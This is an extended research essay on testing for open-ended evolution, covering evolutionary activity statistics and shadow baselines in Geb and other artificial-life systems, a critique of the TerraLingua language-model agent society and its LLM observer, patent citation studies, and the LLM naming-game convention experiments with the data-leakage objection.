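In the earlier example with components A, B and C, suppose the reset shadow contains A at snapshots 2, 3 and 4, and C at snapshot 4.

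| Snapshot | In the real run | In the shadow | Adjusted A | Adjusted B | Adjusted C | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | A, B | A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | A, C | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A, C | A, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | A, C | None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

At snapshot 5, A has an adjusted activity of 5 − 3 = 2 and C has 3 − 1 = 2. The total falls from 8 to 4, and the mean and median fall from 4 to 2. A is older than C but scores no higher, because A would have survived longer under random selection.

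This is a crude measure of merit, because a component gains a point only when the shadow has lost every copy of it. Useful rules in Geb tend to have many spare copies in each genome, and some can survive long periods of random selection, so their adjusted activity understates their advantage. But Channon found that the shadow often lost even the most active components within 1,000 steps, so the interval was long enough for the comparison to work.

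Adjusted activity can fall as well as rise, so the old window for new activity no longer made sense, and Channon replaced it with a threshold based on symmetry. If a component has no advantage, Geb and the reset shadow are equally likely to lose it, so its adjusted activity wanders around zero. The most negative value in a run therefore indicates how far chance can move adjusted activity in either direction, and Channon counted a component as adaptive once its adjusted activity had risen that far above zero. No component's adjusted activity fell as low as −30 in any run, so Channon set the threshold at 30. Each component counts as new only once, at the snapshot when it reaches the threshold.

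Channon ran Geb 20 more times with the new method. In the typical run, which lasted about eight million steps, adjusted total, mean and median activity all kept rising and new activity was positive, so Geb stayed in class 3. Five runs failed, three because the population effectively died out and two because the only species stopped reproducing.

Geb's genomes can grow indefinitely, but Channon argued that this alone doesn't explain the rise. If parents and victims in Geb were chosen at random, as they are in the shadow, the two runs would differ only by chance, and adjusted activity would fluctuate around zero however long the genomes became.

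The revised test gives much better evidence of continuing adaptation than the original, but it still doesn't show what the agents were adapting to do. Channon called this a significant weakness of Geb, whose new behaviours are practically impossible to identify after the early stages.

### Attempts to fool the test

A test is more convincing if people have tried to fool it and failed. In *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2005), Stout and Spector tried to get a class 3 result from systems that nobody would consider lifelike. Channon summarises their attempts in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024). Some populations changed only by random drift, some evolved under a fixed fitness formula, and others evolved under a formula that changed at regular intervals, with simple formulas tried before more complex ones.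 None of these systems reached class 3.

Stout and Spector found a trade-off between innovation and persistence when they used simple formulas. They concluded that to get both, the formula must keep changing so that new adaptations are always needed, but must also keep the old ones useful. They thought no simple formula was likely to do this. They also considered Channon's component-level adjustment particularly important, because an ordinary shadow can drift away from the real population and produce spurious results.

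These failures rule out some obvious tricks, but others might work. In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues argued that it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without resembling what most people mean by open-ended evolution. They also found a gap in Channon's use of the median. If just over half of a system's components are useful and never change, median activity will rise forever, even if the rest of the system is capable only of bounded evolution. Resetting the shadow doesn't help, because selection really is preserving the unchanging components.

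### Persistence without a shadow

Building a shadow requires finding every point where selection acts and making the choice there random, which is difficult in many systems. Dolson and colleagues proposed a persistence filter as an easier alternative. A researcher labels every individual alive at some moment, lets the labels pass to their descendants, and waits for a fixed number of generations, t. Only components whose lineages survive to the end count as meaningful.

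They calculate four measures from the components that pass.

| MODES measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Change | The number of components that pass now but did not pass at the previous time point |
| Novelty | The number of components that pass for the first time in the experiment |
| Complexity | The largest number of informative sites in any genome that passes |
| Ecology | The variety of the components that pass, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share |

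A site in a genome is informative if removing it, or replacing it with something inert, lowers fitness.

Lineages can also pass the filter by luck. In an asexual population of N individuals without selection, one individual alive today will eventually be the ancestor of everyone. The median time is 2N generations, but it can take much longer. A short filter therefore lets many lucky lineages through. Even a very long one lets at least one through as long as the population survives, so passing the filter is not in itself evidence of merit. Dolson and colleagues reply that selection usually shortens these times, so fairly short filters work in practice. In most of their experiments, they set t equal to the population size.

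Dolson and colleagues evolved strings of bits under nine sets of conditions, and only the populations with a high mutation rate were still reliably producing novelty at the end. They attribute this to drift, which kept new lineages alive for longer than t. The novelty measure therefore included variants that had survived without any advantage.

Channon replied in 2024 that persistence alone cannot adequately replace a shadow, because the purpose of the adjustment is to exclude persistence that isn't adaptive. Dolson and colleagues had already acknowledged that their filter does not fully remove neutral processes. They saw this mainly as an advantage, because drift can be an important part of evolution. They also wanted to compare the effects of different settings, and the measures worked well for that. In Avida, a system of self-copying programs, complexity kept rising when the programs earned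 extra computing time for logic tasks. Without those rewards, it rose quickly, then fell and levelled off. However, Channon's objection seems right when the claim is that selection produced the novelty.

### Channon's five steps

Channon's 2024 procedure tests for what researchers call Tokyo type 1 open-ended evolution, the continuing production of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. It has five steps:

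1. Calculate total activity without a shadow. If it is bounded, stop.
2. Build a shadow, reset it after every snapshot, and calculate the adjusted activity of each component.
3. Classify the system as unbounded if adjusted total and median activity both grow without limit and new activity stays positive.
4. Raise physical limits such as the population size, and check whether diversity and complexity reach a higher ceiling each time.
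5. Measure how quickly complexity grows as those limits rise.

The first step saves work because it needs only a record of when each component existed. Apart from the biosphere, the only self-contained systems Channon knew of that had passed it were Geb and a computational ecosystem built by Pichler. Of the two, only Geb had gone on to pass the third step.

The fourth step is necessary because no real system can have unlimited diversity. A computer runs out of memory, and even the biosphere has a finite number of atoms. Geb passed this step too, but at the fifth step its complexity grew only with the logarithm of its limits. Channon extrapolated from a world with room for 6,400 agents to one with room for 6.4 quadrillion. He estimated that the most complex agent there would have only about 53 active rules, compared with about 20,000 protein-coding genes in humans.

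### The Tree of Life Simulation

de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied the first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation, a program that Sinapayen had written. It has a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and agents with random traits keep appearing in the central 30 by 30 area. They inherit traits such as speed, the energy they can store, their maximum age and the age at which they can reproduce. Agents reproduce by cloning themselves, with a 50 per cent chance that the clone is a mutant. They get energy by eating other agents in the same cell. To eat another agent, they must have a sensor that detects one of its traits, and they must have more energy than it does.

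At first most agents die without offspring. Within a few hundred steps, some lineages usually establish themselves. When de Pinho and Sinapayen plotted the agents' traits against their time of birth, they could see the population split into branches.

They chose single trait values as components, such as a speed of 3 or a limit of six offspring per step. They ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each and left out agents that had appeared at random instead of being born.

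| Statistic | Unbounded | Bounded | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total activity, no shadow | 8 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs |
| Adjusted total activity | 0 runs | 20 runs | 0 runs |
| Adjusted median activity | 0 runs | 20 runs | 0 runs |

In all 20 runs, new activity was zero most of the time, so none passed the third step. Without a shadow, the eight rising curves could have supported a claim of open-ended evolution.

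Adjusted total and median activity fell below zero rather than just levelling off. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection preserved more variety, so most components existed only in the shadow. This can't be the whole explanation, because the adjusted total includes only components present in the real run. A trait value can lower the total only if it is in the real population now but was missing from it at some earlier snapshots when the shadow had it. This could easily happen, since a mutation can bring back a speed of 3, for example, after it has died out.

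Chance alone would have left the adjusted figures near zero, according to Channon's argument about random selection. Their steady fall suggests that selection was acting in the simulation, but mostly by removing trait values sooner than random deaths would have. Strongly negative figures also make the test for new activity harder to pass, because the most negative figure sets the threshold, so some useful trait values may have fallen short of it.

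De Pinho and Sinapayen classified all the curves by eye and recommend a more systematic method. This matters most for the first step, where they could not classify eight of the 20 runs. Dolson and colleagues had proposed fitting several mathematical models to each curve and checking whether the best-fitting one has an upper limit. This would make the judgement easier to repeat, although a finite run can't show what would have happened later.

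The choice of component could also change the result, because counting single trait values can miss new combinations of those values. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest repeating the test with individuals or species as the components, and note that a larger map or a different energy supply might also change the result.

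## TerraLingua: a claim of open-ended culture

Nobody could tell what Geb's later agents were adapting to do, so Channon has called for an artificial system in which people can watch new behaviours evolve, partly to check that the statistics measure the right thing. Populations of language-model agents look promising for this because the agents write in ordinary language.

Najarro and colleagues base their proposal in *Conversable Complexity* on this advantage. Artificial-life researchers already work with software, robots and chemical systems. *Conversable Complexity* proposes a fourth kind of system, made of language-model agents that have lasting memories, share a stock of tools they can add to, and can act without instructions or decline to act. Each agent is far more complicated than one of Geb's, but researchers can read its messages and ask it questions. If the population develops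 a new tool, researchers can watch one agent write it and others build on it.

TerraLingua is a simulated world from Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. Paolo and colleagues (2026) report that its agents developed cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government and a growing body of shared writing. They conclude that cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the work of earlier ones, is "not unique to biological systems". The agents' writing is easy to read, but reading it doesn't show why some of it lasted or where its ideas came from.

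### A world with hunger, death and writing

TerraLingua is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose opposite edges join. Each run starts with 20 agents, all using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model from 2025. An agent begins with 50 units of energy, loses one at every step and gains more by walking onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or when it is 100 steps old. It can use 50 units to produce a child, which inherits the parent's personality with random changes. The personality is a list of numbers for traits such as honesty, openness and dominance, and the harness includes it in every prompt.

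At each step, an agent sees the food, agents and text objects near it, along with a short note it wrote to itself at the previous step. It then chooses one action, such as moving, giving energy or stealing it, and can also send a message to every agent in view. Another action is to create a text object, a named piece of writing that stays in a cell for as long as its creator specifies, possibly forever. The writing appears in the prompt of any agent that enters the cell or carries the object, and that agent can edit, move or destroy the object. Paolo and colleagues call these objects artifacts, but they don't mean spurious results.

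The team ran eight versions of this world five times each. A run lasted 3,000 steps unless the population died out first. In the main version, called Core, food was scarce, and the team told agents in the prompt that they had no set goal and could explore, survive, cooperate, compete or fight. The table gives the team's averages for Core and five of the other versions. In one of the remaining two, agents had no personality traits, and in the other they used 10 units of energy for each text object.

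| Condition | Difference from Core | Duration in steps | Text objects per agent | Depth of longest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Long Memory | Prompt includes 20 past steps instead of 1 | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| No Motivation | No advice about goals | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Creative | Instruction to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 | Not stated |
| Inert | Agents cannot see text objects once created | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
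| Abundance | Plentiful food and 20 past steps | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

A lineage is a chain of text objects, each building on an earlier one, and its depth is the number of links. In one Core run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for collaboration, then to a protocol for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. Late in another run, an agent used a text object to order all agents to report to a command hub. Other agents responded with manifestos for freedom, and in a later text object an agent threatened to punish unauthorised collaboration with destruction.

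Paolo and colleagues consider Core the best setting for cumulative culture because its populations lasted a long time and kept writing. They argue that agents need shared writing more than they need longer memories. But Long Memory produced even deeper lineages than Core, although its populations lasted less than half as long.

TerraLingua also measured the complexity of the agents' writing by combining how rare its words were, how large it was after compression, how poorly an older language model predicted it and how deeply its grammar was nested. Creative populations scored highest, at 0.73, compared with 0.68 for Core and 0.60 for Inert. But Creative populations survived for only 108 steps on average, barely more than one full agent lifetime. That left little time for culture to accumulate, so the instruction to be creative is a simpler explanation for their complex writing than accumulated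 culture.

### What the eight conditions compare

The eight conditions show how food, memory, personality, prompt wording and access to text objects affected the results. None was a neutral shadow, because none left it to chance which text objects lasted or spread. There was also no isolated baseline to show what the same agents would have written alone, because agents could exchange messages in every condition.

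Inert comes closest to an isolated baseline. Its populations lived longest and wrote a lot, but their deepest lineages averaged 51 links instead of 175. This is the best evidence in the study that reading text objects helped agents build on earlier work. Agents could have produced the remaining 51 links by passing on ideas in messages or by continuing their own earlier writing from memory. Some of the links may also be false, because a language model inferred them.

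Evidence of cultural norms, however, was more frequent in the Inert condition than in any other, at 0.63 per community. Paolo and colleagues infer that agents can spread norms by talking, but that such norms probably don't last without writing. Alternatively, the model might have produced the same polite, cooperative phrases in each agent separately. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a condition with neither messages nor shared text objects.

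Each condition also had only five runs, and most were short by the standards of artificial life. An average Core run lasted about 17 full lifetimes, while Channon followed Geb for millions of steps. A trend over 17 lifetimes is weak evidence about whether a population would keep producing new forms indefinitely.

### The AI Anthropologist

A single run can generate thousands of text objects, too many for the team to read closely, so they gave the job to an "AI Anthropologist", a set of prompts for two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the logs after a run has ended, so it can't influence the agents and they can't try to please it, although Najarro and colleagues describe it as embedded in the society, like an ethnographer living among the people under study. It can still introduce structure into the results that the society never had.

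The lineages depend entirely on Claude Haiku's judgements. For each new text object, the model received the text, the author's reasoning, memory and observations, and a list of earlier text objects that might be its ancestors. It had to name any that had inspired the new one and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. When Paolo and colleagues measured depth, they kept only links with a confidence of at least 0.7. They treat the large number of links that remain at high confidence as a sign of real inheritance, but the model's confidence does not measure how often such links are correct.

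Deep chains are not strong evidence of inheritance either. Suppose an observer linked every new text object to one picked at random from the ten before it. Each link would go back 5.5 places on average, so after 1,000 text objects the chains would be about 180 links deep, even though nobody had inherited anything. Claude surely did better than random, but agents in the same world write about the same few subjects, and an observer looking for signs that one text inspired another could easily mistake similarity for descent.

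The comparison with Inert doesn't settle this, because hiding text objects from the agents also removed them from the observations that Claude read. Claude may have inferred fewer links simply because it saw less evidence of contact. A better check would be to offer Claude candidate ancestors from a different run of the same condition. No agent could have read them, so every link would be false, and counting them would indicate how many false links to expect among the real ones. The team has released its code and data, so other researchers could try this without rerunning the simulation.

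Claude Sonnet scored each text object's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with everything written earlier in the same run. Most objects scored zero. In Core, 0.21 per cent scored above 4.2, compared with 1.06 per cent in Abundance. These percentages depend partly on how much a population writes. If two populations each write ten highly novel objects and then only repeat themselves, the rate is 1 per cent for one that writes 1,000 objects in total and 0.2 per cent for one that writes 5,000.

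The scores also reflect what a text describes, whether or not it works. One text object described an "Energy Sharing Hub" and told readers to activate it to transfer 10 units of energy. It scored 4, the level for a substantially new idea, mechanism or purpose. The hub couldn't transfer energy, because text objects in TerraLingua can't change the physical world. Agents could already give one another energy without it. The text might still have encouraged sharing, but only the agents' later actions could show that.

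Another text object, which Paolo and colleagues present as an example of coordination, divided the map into zones to reduce crowding, with north defined as y > 2 and east as x > 1. The text reads like coordination, but TerraLingua has no shared coordinates. Every agent sees itself at (0, 0) at every step, so the zones move with the agent. An agent could have kept to its zone only by tracking all its moves since reading the text.

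For social behaviour, the team gave the observer a list of tags that included hierarchy, economy, division of labour and institutionalisation. As safeguards, the observer had to support each event or behaviour with exact quotations, could report that nothing had emerged, and checked its annotations against the logs in a second pass. The prompts for this second pass cover only events and behaviours, so the tags for emergent properties, such as division of labour, were not checked in this way. When the observer sorted text objects by social role, it was instructed to choose the most complex category that applied, which favours institutions over simple notes.

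Some of the group structure came from an ordinary algorithm, which sorted agents into communities by how strongly they had interacted and counted exchanging a text object ten times as much as exchanging a message. The team then found that an average text object reached 41 per cent of agents within a community and 6 per cent of those outside it. Part of this gap follows from how communities were defined, because agents that shared text objects were more likely to be placed in the same one.

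Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that their observer can misclassify events. They announce a comparison with human assessments but report no results. They averaged five novelty scores for each text object, which reduces random variation but not any bias the scores share. Agents and observer both run on models trained on human writing, so an agent may write something that sounds like a constitution, and the observer may classify it as one, without any change in how the population behaves.

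### Patents as an evolving population

Activity statistics would measure which texts a population keeps using, without relying on a language model to judge what is interesting. Researchers have already applied them to human culture. Skusa and Bedau (2003) took up the comparison with biology in *Towards a Comparison of Evolutionary Creativity in Biological and Cultural Evolution*. Later work on patents shows in detail how to build a shadow for written records.

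Buchanan, Packard and Bedau, in *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records*, studied more than three million US patents issued between 1976 and 2009. They treated each patent as a component and each later patent's citation of it as a use, so a patent's activity was the number of citations it had received so far. This is closer to Bedau and Packard's original counters, which recorded how often a bug used a rule, than to the later measure based on age. Counting uses suits patents because a patent stays on record forever, whether or not anyone builds on it.

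The shadow contained one imaginary patent for every real one, with the same date and number of citations to earlier patents, but the cited patents were picked at random, each with an equal chance. The most cited real patents covered inkjet printing, a method of copying DNA, and stents, the small tubes that hold blood vessels open. They received orders of magnitude more citations than any patent in the shadow.

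Buchanan and colleagues then looked for artifacts in the counts. The average patent cited about three times as many others at the end of the period as at the beginning, so they adjusted each citation's weight for the number of citations being made and the number of patents available to cite. They also corrected for fields in which patents cite more heavily, and reduced the weight of citations between patents with the same owner to a quarter. Inkjet patents fell sharply in the ranking because most belonged to Canon, whose later patents cited its earlier ones. All three technologies still stayed among the leaders.

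Buchanan and colleagues call this convincing evidence of Darwinian evolution, but their shadow is a weaker baseline than Echo's. Echo's shadow gave a common genotype more chances to reproduce than a rare one, whereas the patent shadow gives a patent with 500 citations the same chance of receiving the next one as a patent with none. Real inventors and examiners may find a patent because others have cited it, so an early lead in citations could attract more citations. The comparison therefore rules out citation at random with equal chances, but not random copying.

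### Applying the statistics to text

Paolo and colleagues calculated no activity statistics for TerraLingua. In their survey of language-model agent populations, Najarro and colleagues mention no use of these statistics on such agents, though they cite Geb as a system designed to sustain novelty. Anyone applying these statistics to TerraLingua would first have to choose what to count as a component.

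One text object from the dispute over the command hub includes the words "entities should seek their own goals and collaborate freely". Another, written eight steps later, changes "should" to "must" and adds that mandates are outdated.

| Component | Do the two texts count as one? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | No | Every rewording looks like an innovation, and the old wording seems to die out |
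| Cluster of paraphrases | Probably | The result depends on how similar two texts must be |
| Rule that agents follow | Only if agents act on both in the same way | Agents may have acted like that before reading either |

Exact strings are easy to count but of little interest. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a model by Hintze that keeps producing new entities that are statistically much the same, and language models can likewise reword a greeting indefinitely. Clusters of paraphrases are closer to what people mean by an idea. The overview also describes a patent study in which an algorithm detected new clusters of technology as the data came in, without a list of technologies made beforehand. The researchers still had to decide in advance to count clusters. Researchers studying TerraLingua would also need to decide, before looking at the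 results, how similar texts must be to belong to the same cluster. Otherwise, they could adjust the threshold until lineages appeared.

The rules that agents follow matter most to a claim about norms, and they are the hardest component to measure. A rule telling agents to share food counts as followed only if agents who have read it share more than similar agents who have not. Without this comparison, almost any friendly rule could look successful because the model already tends to cooperate.

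The researcher must next decide what counts as use. The mere existence of a text object is a poor measure, because its creator can make it permanent even if nobody ever reads it. Reading is a better measure, but agents in TerraLingua read whatever lies in the cell they enter, so a dull note beside a rich food source may have more readers than a useful one elsewhere. Picking up a text object, editing it, giving it to another agent or repeating its content in a new text involves more of a choice. As with Canon's patents, a researcher should give less weight to an agent's use of its own writing.

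The shadow has to replace these choices with random ones and leave everything else alone. Whenever an agent in the real run uses a text object, the shadow would credit one picked at random from those the agent could have used then. Whenever a text object disappears, the shadow would remove a random one. This preserves the effects of location, timing and the amount of writing. If a cluster of texts then had much more activity in the real run than in the shadow, the agents must have preferred it to the available alternatives. Over a long run, the researcher would also reset the shadow at intervals, as Channon did.

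A shadow like this needs only the logs, so it takes little compute. But it reuses texts that the agents wrote after reading the texts that had survived. To find out what they would have written if a random set of texts had survived instead, a researcher would have to run the agents again in a world where the program removes text objects at random.

### Retrieval from training

Even a perfect shadow would leave a difficulty that Echo and Geb did not have, because language-model agents do not produce variations blindly. A mutation in Echo changes a chromosome whether or not the change is useful, and most changes are useless. A language-model agent that edits a food-sharing rule usually writes a sensible one, because its model has learned from a vast number of human rules.

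This doesn't in itself prevent evolution by selection. In *Artificial life illuminates human hyper-creativity*, Bedau (2004) describes human culture as a population of ideas that people change sometimes by accident, as when they misremember something, and sometimes on purpose. Either kind of change can spread or disappear. Bedau also distinguishes new variants of an existing theme, such as another fugue, from new themes, such as the first fugue. He considers new themes much harder to explain, and they matter most for open-ended culture.

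In a population of language-model agents, the first sophisticated work may come from training. One TerraLingua agent created a "Collaboration Wiki" at step 30, when none of the original agents had lived a third of its maximum lifespan. The wiki had instructions for contributors and a list of what five agents had added or shared. The list must have come from events in the run, but the idea of a wiki almost certainly came from the model's training data, which would have contained many examples. The observer's novelty score can't separate these two sources, because it compares a text only with earlier texts from the same run.

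The prompt can supply ideas in the same way. In several runs, agents wrote guides that assigned exploration to agents high in openness and route planning to those high in conscientiousness. Paolo and colleagues treat this as division of labour, but the agents' prompts already named these personality traits and briefly explained them.

Activity statistics would not solve this problem, because they measure what a population keeps and not where it came from. If agents kept using the wiki and ignored other texts, the wiki's activity would exceed its shadow's. That result would be correct, since the population did prefer the wiki. New activity would also stay positive as long as the model could supply useful ideas that the agents had not tried yet. Human culture contains enough such ideas to last a 3,000-step run, so the population could appear open-ended without inventing anything.

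It is unclear whether TerraLingua belongs in the same category as Geb. Channon calls a system "self-contained" only if it has no ongoing activity from nature or from other systems. The global economy and internet traffic don't qualify, because people keep acting in them. TerraLingua meets the wording of this definition, since nobody intervenes during a run and the model's weights stay fixed.

TerraLingua does not serve the purpose of Channon's definition nearly as well. Channon wants self-contained systems to learn how a system can generate novelty by itself. Suppose a programmer gave Geb a library of successful genomes from other worlds and let mutations copy pieces from it. Nothing would enter from outside during the run, but a steady supply of new adaptations would no longer show that Geb had produced them. A language model's weights are such a library. In this respect, TerraLingua is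 closer to the patent record, where human inventors supply the new ideas and the statistics show which ones later inventors use.

### Three comparisons in an invented society

Suppose 20 agents live together for 500 steps in a world like TerraLingua, without births or deaths. At the end, 60 per cent of the surviving text objects state a rule for sharing food. The researchers make three comparisons, each repeated over many runs:

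1. They replay the record of everything the agents wrote, but choose at random which text object disappears each time one is lost.
2. They put each agent alone in its own copy of the world, where food vanishes at the rate at which the others would have eaten it, and pool the 20 collections of text.
3. They describe the world to the model and ask it directly, many times, to write a rule for such a society.

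| Source of the texts | Share that state a food-sharing rule | Difference from the full society |
|---|---|---|
| Full society | 60% | None |
| Random retention | 45% | 15 points |
| Agents cut off from one another | 35% | 25 points |
| Model asked directly | 30% | 30 points |

The first comparison shows that food-sharing rules survived more often than expected by chance. The second shows that contact between agents made these rules more common. The third shows that the model often writes such rules even when run without other agents, so their presence is not evidence that the agents invented them.

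The third comparison needs care with rare ideas. If the model writes a rule once in 1,000 requests, 100 requests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, while a society that writes 10,000 text objects will almost certainly include it. The researchers might then report the rule as a new invention only because the society had a hundred times as many chances to produce it. To avoid this, they would need to ask the model about as often as the agents wrote, and to vary the wording, since a hungry agent's prompt differs from a direct question.

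The comparisons overlap, so their differences of 15, 25 and 30 points can't be treated as the separate contributions of selection, interaction and whatever the society added to the model's training. Together they add up to 70 points, more than the 60 there are to explain. Agents that live alone can't keep or discard one another's texts, so isolating them removes some of the selection as well as the conversation. Asking the model directly removes both, along with the hunger, the memories and the surroundings. Random retention removes less of the selection than it seems to, because the agents wrote the replayed texts after reading the ones that had really survived.

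The size of one effect can also depend on whether another is present. Suppose the researchers replay the isolated agents' records with random retention too, and the share falls only from 35 to 34 per cent. Selection then raises the share by 15 points when agents can read one another's texts and by 1 point when they can't, so neither figure is the effect of selection in general.

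## The naming game: conventions and data leakage

TerraLingua's agents could do so many things that it is hard to say what they would have done without one another. Agents in the naming game can do much less. They meet in pairs, each tries to say the same name as its partner, and the researcher records the names they choose. Researchers also know how the game goes when very simple programs play it, so they already have a null model. The best-known dispute over data leakage in agent populations concerns the naming game.

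### A game that needs no language model

In the standard version, which dates from 2006, each agent keeps a list of possible names for an object, and all the lists start empty. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives the rules:

1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker says a random name from its list. If the list is empty, it first draws a name from a common pool.
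3. If the listener's list contains that name, both agents delete every other name they have.
4. If it doesn't, the listener adds the name to its list.

If a speaker with M and Q on its list says M to a listener with M and X, both delete their other names and will say M to whoever they meet next. Names that spread early get onto more lists and survive more deletions, and eventually every list holds the same single name. The number of interactions this takes grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, so a population four times as large needs about eight times as many interactions. No agent aims for general agreement, and every name has the same chance of winning.

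### The experiment with language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let language models choose the names. Their populations usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model and choosing from a pool of ten letters. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. At each step, the harness picked two agents at random and prompted each for a letter.

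The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2. Both would gain 100 points if they chose the same letter and lose 50 if they didn't, and each player's aim was to collect as many points as possible. The prompt also listed the letters both players had chosen and the points in each of the agent's last five encounters. It didn't mention a population, and it called every past partner "Player 2", although the agent had usually met several. The harness shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every encounter, so agents could not agree simply by all choosing the first one.

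Partners rarely matched at first, but eventually every agent in a population gave the same letter. With three of the four models, this took no more than about 15 population rounds. Populations also converged with up to 200 agents and with pools of up to 26 letters. Agents that choose evenly among ten letters when they have no history would match about one time in ten, so the agreement must have come from interaction. The 26-letter pool is an exception, because agents with no history already strongly preferred A and the populations settled on A. The model prior alone could have produced much of that agreement.

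The second result is about which name wins. Ashery and colleagues cut the pool to two letters, Q and M, and asked agents with empty memories to choose between them thousands of times. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference, yet the populations favoured M, in some cases every time. The researchers call this collective bias.

For the third result, the team filled every agent's memory with one letter and then added committed agents, which always gave the other letter. They counted how many committed agents it took to switch the whole population to that other letter. The table combines the counts for the second and third results from the supplement to the team's preprint.

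| Model | First choices of M, with no history | Runs that ended on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48.7% of 5,000 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 50.8% of 10,000 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% of 10,000 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 50.1% of 10,000 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

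In a comparable experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the group's convention. Among the models, the committed share needed ranged from zero to a 67 per cent majority.

### Could the favourite be luck?

Some name has to win each run, so a favourite can appear by chance. Suppose a researcher runs a two-name population 20 times, and M wins 17. If the names are equally likely to win, the chance of 17 or more wins for M is

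(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013

where the four numbers on top count the ways to get 17, 18, 19 and 20 wins. The researcher would have been just as impressed by 17 wins for Q, so the two-sided probability is twice that, or about 0.003. Luck is a poor explanation.

The same calculation gives mixed results for the real data. For both Llama-3 models and for Llama-2, the probability is far below one in a million. For Claude's 26 wins out of 40, it is about 0.08, too high for most researchers to accept as evidence of bias. When Llama-3-70B populations chose between F and J, F won 24 runs out of 40, with a probability of about 0.27. Ashery and colleagues count both of these as collective bias, but both results could easily occur if the two options were equally likely to win.

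Ruling out equal chances does not show where the bias came from. Agents may start with a slight preference, too small for the test to detect, which interaction then magnifies. In the rule-only game, a small built-in preference for one name is enough to make that name win. This can't explain the Llama-3-70B result, because its agents leaned very slightly towards Q but its populations always settled on M.

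### How the bias arises

Ashery and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in how agents respond to their histories. After one encounter, agents on Llama-3.1-70B kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time if it had matched their partner's, and switched to their partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time if it had not. Averaged over the possible histories, neither letter had a significant advantage.

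At the third encounter, the model first responded differently to a history than to the same history with Q and M swapped, so it was not treating the two letters alike.

| First two encounters | Chance of M next | Chance of Q next if the letters are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Said M and heard Q, then said Q and heard M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Said Q and heard Q, then said Q and heard M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
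| Said Q and heard M, then said M and heard M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Said M and heard M, then said M and heard M | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Over all eight histories, the average chance of choosing M was 56.3 per cent. Nearly four fifths of the lean towards M comes from the first row, where the agent's last two attempts failed. As more agents choose M, those who choose it match their partners more often, which strengthens the lean.

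Instruction tuning is probably not the cause. The team ran the same test on the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had only been pretrained, using two random six-character strings. It had almost no preference between them at the first encounter and chose one 63 per cent of the time at the second. However, the team tested only the model's responses and did not run a population of such agents.

### The pruning objection

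Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the experiment shows much less than it seems to. They first object to a line in the simulation code that cuts an agent's list down to the last matched name, as in step 3 of the rule-only game. That makes another match on the same name more likely, so it would be trivial that the model picks it again.

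In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game and don't deny that the code uses it. They say the interesting question is how pairs that have agreed on different names end up with the same one.

The pruning line that both sides are arguing about appears to belong to the rule-only game that the team used for comparison, not to the language-model experiment. The experiment's prompt contained the last five encounters, including failures, and the third row of the table above shows Q still in the agent's history after a match on M. A later paper from the same group gives equations for the memory in which each new encounter replaces only the oldest one. The README in cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, the critics' copy of the code, lists the file with the pruning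 line as one of two scripts for generating the theoretical model's data.

The objection does apply to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation*, which uses a language model within the standard rules. The listener's model is given the listener's list and the speaker's word, and can only answer yes or no. If it answers yes, the harness reduces both agents' lists to that word. A coin toss in place of the model would also eventually lead to agreement, because every "yes" removes words and no new ones can enter once the lists have filled.

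Even without pruning, convergence is weak evidence of anything special about language models. The prompt includes the rule that matching is rewarded, and much simpler programs converge too. Ashery and colleagues report that the rule-only game reproduces the course of convergence in their populations.

### The leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the models may already know how such experiments end. They gave each of 14 models the description of the game ten times and asked whether it resembled any existing theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted the convergence. In the example they print, GPT-4.1 gave all three answers but did not name the naming game. The 14 models included only one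 of the four used in the original study, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and a later release of another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

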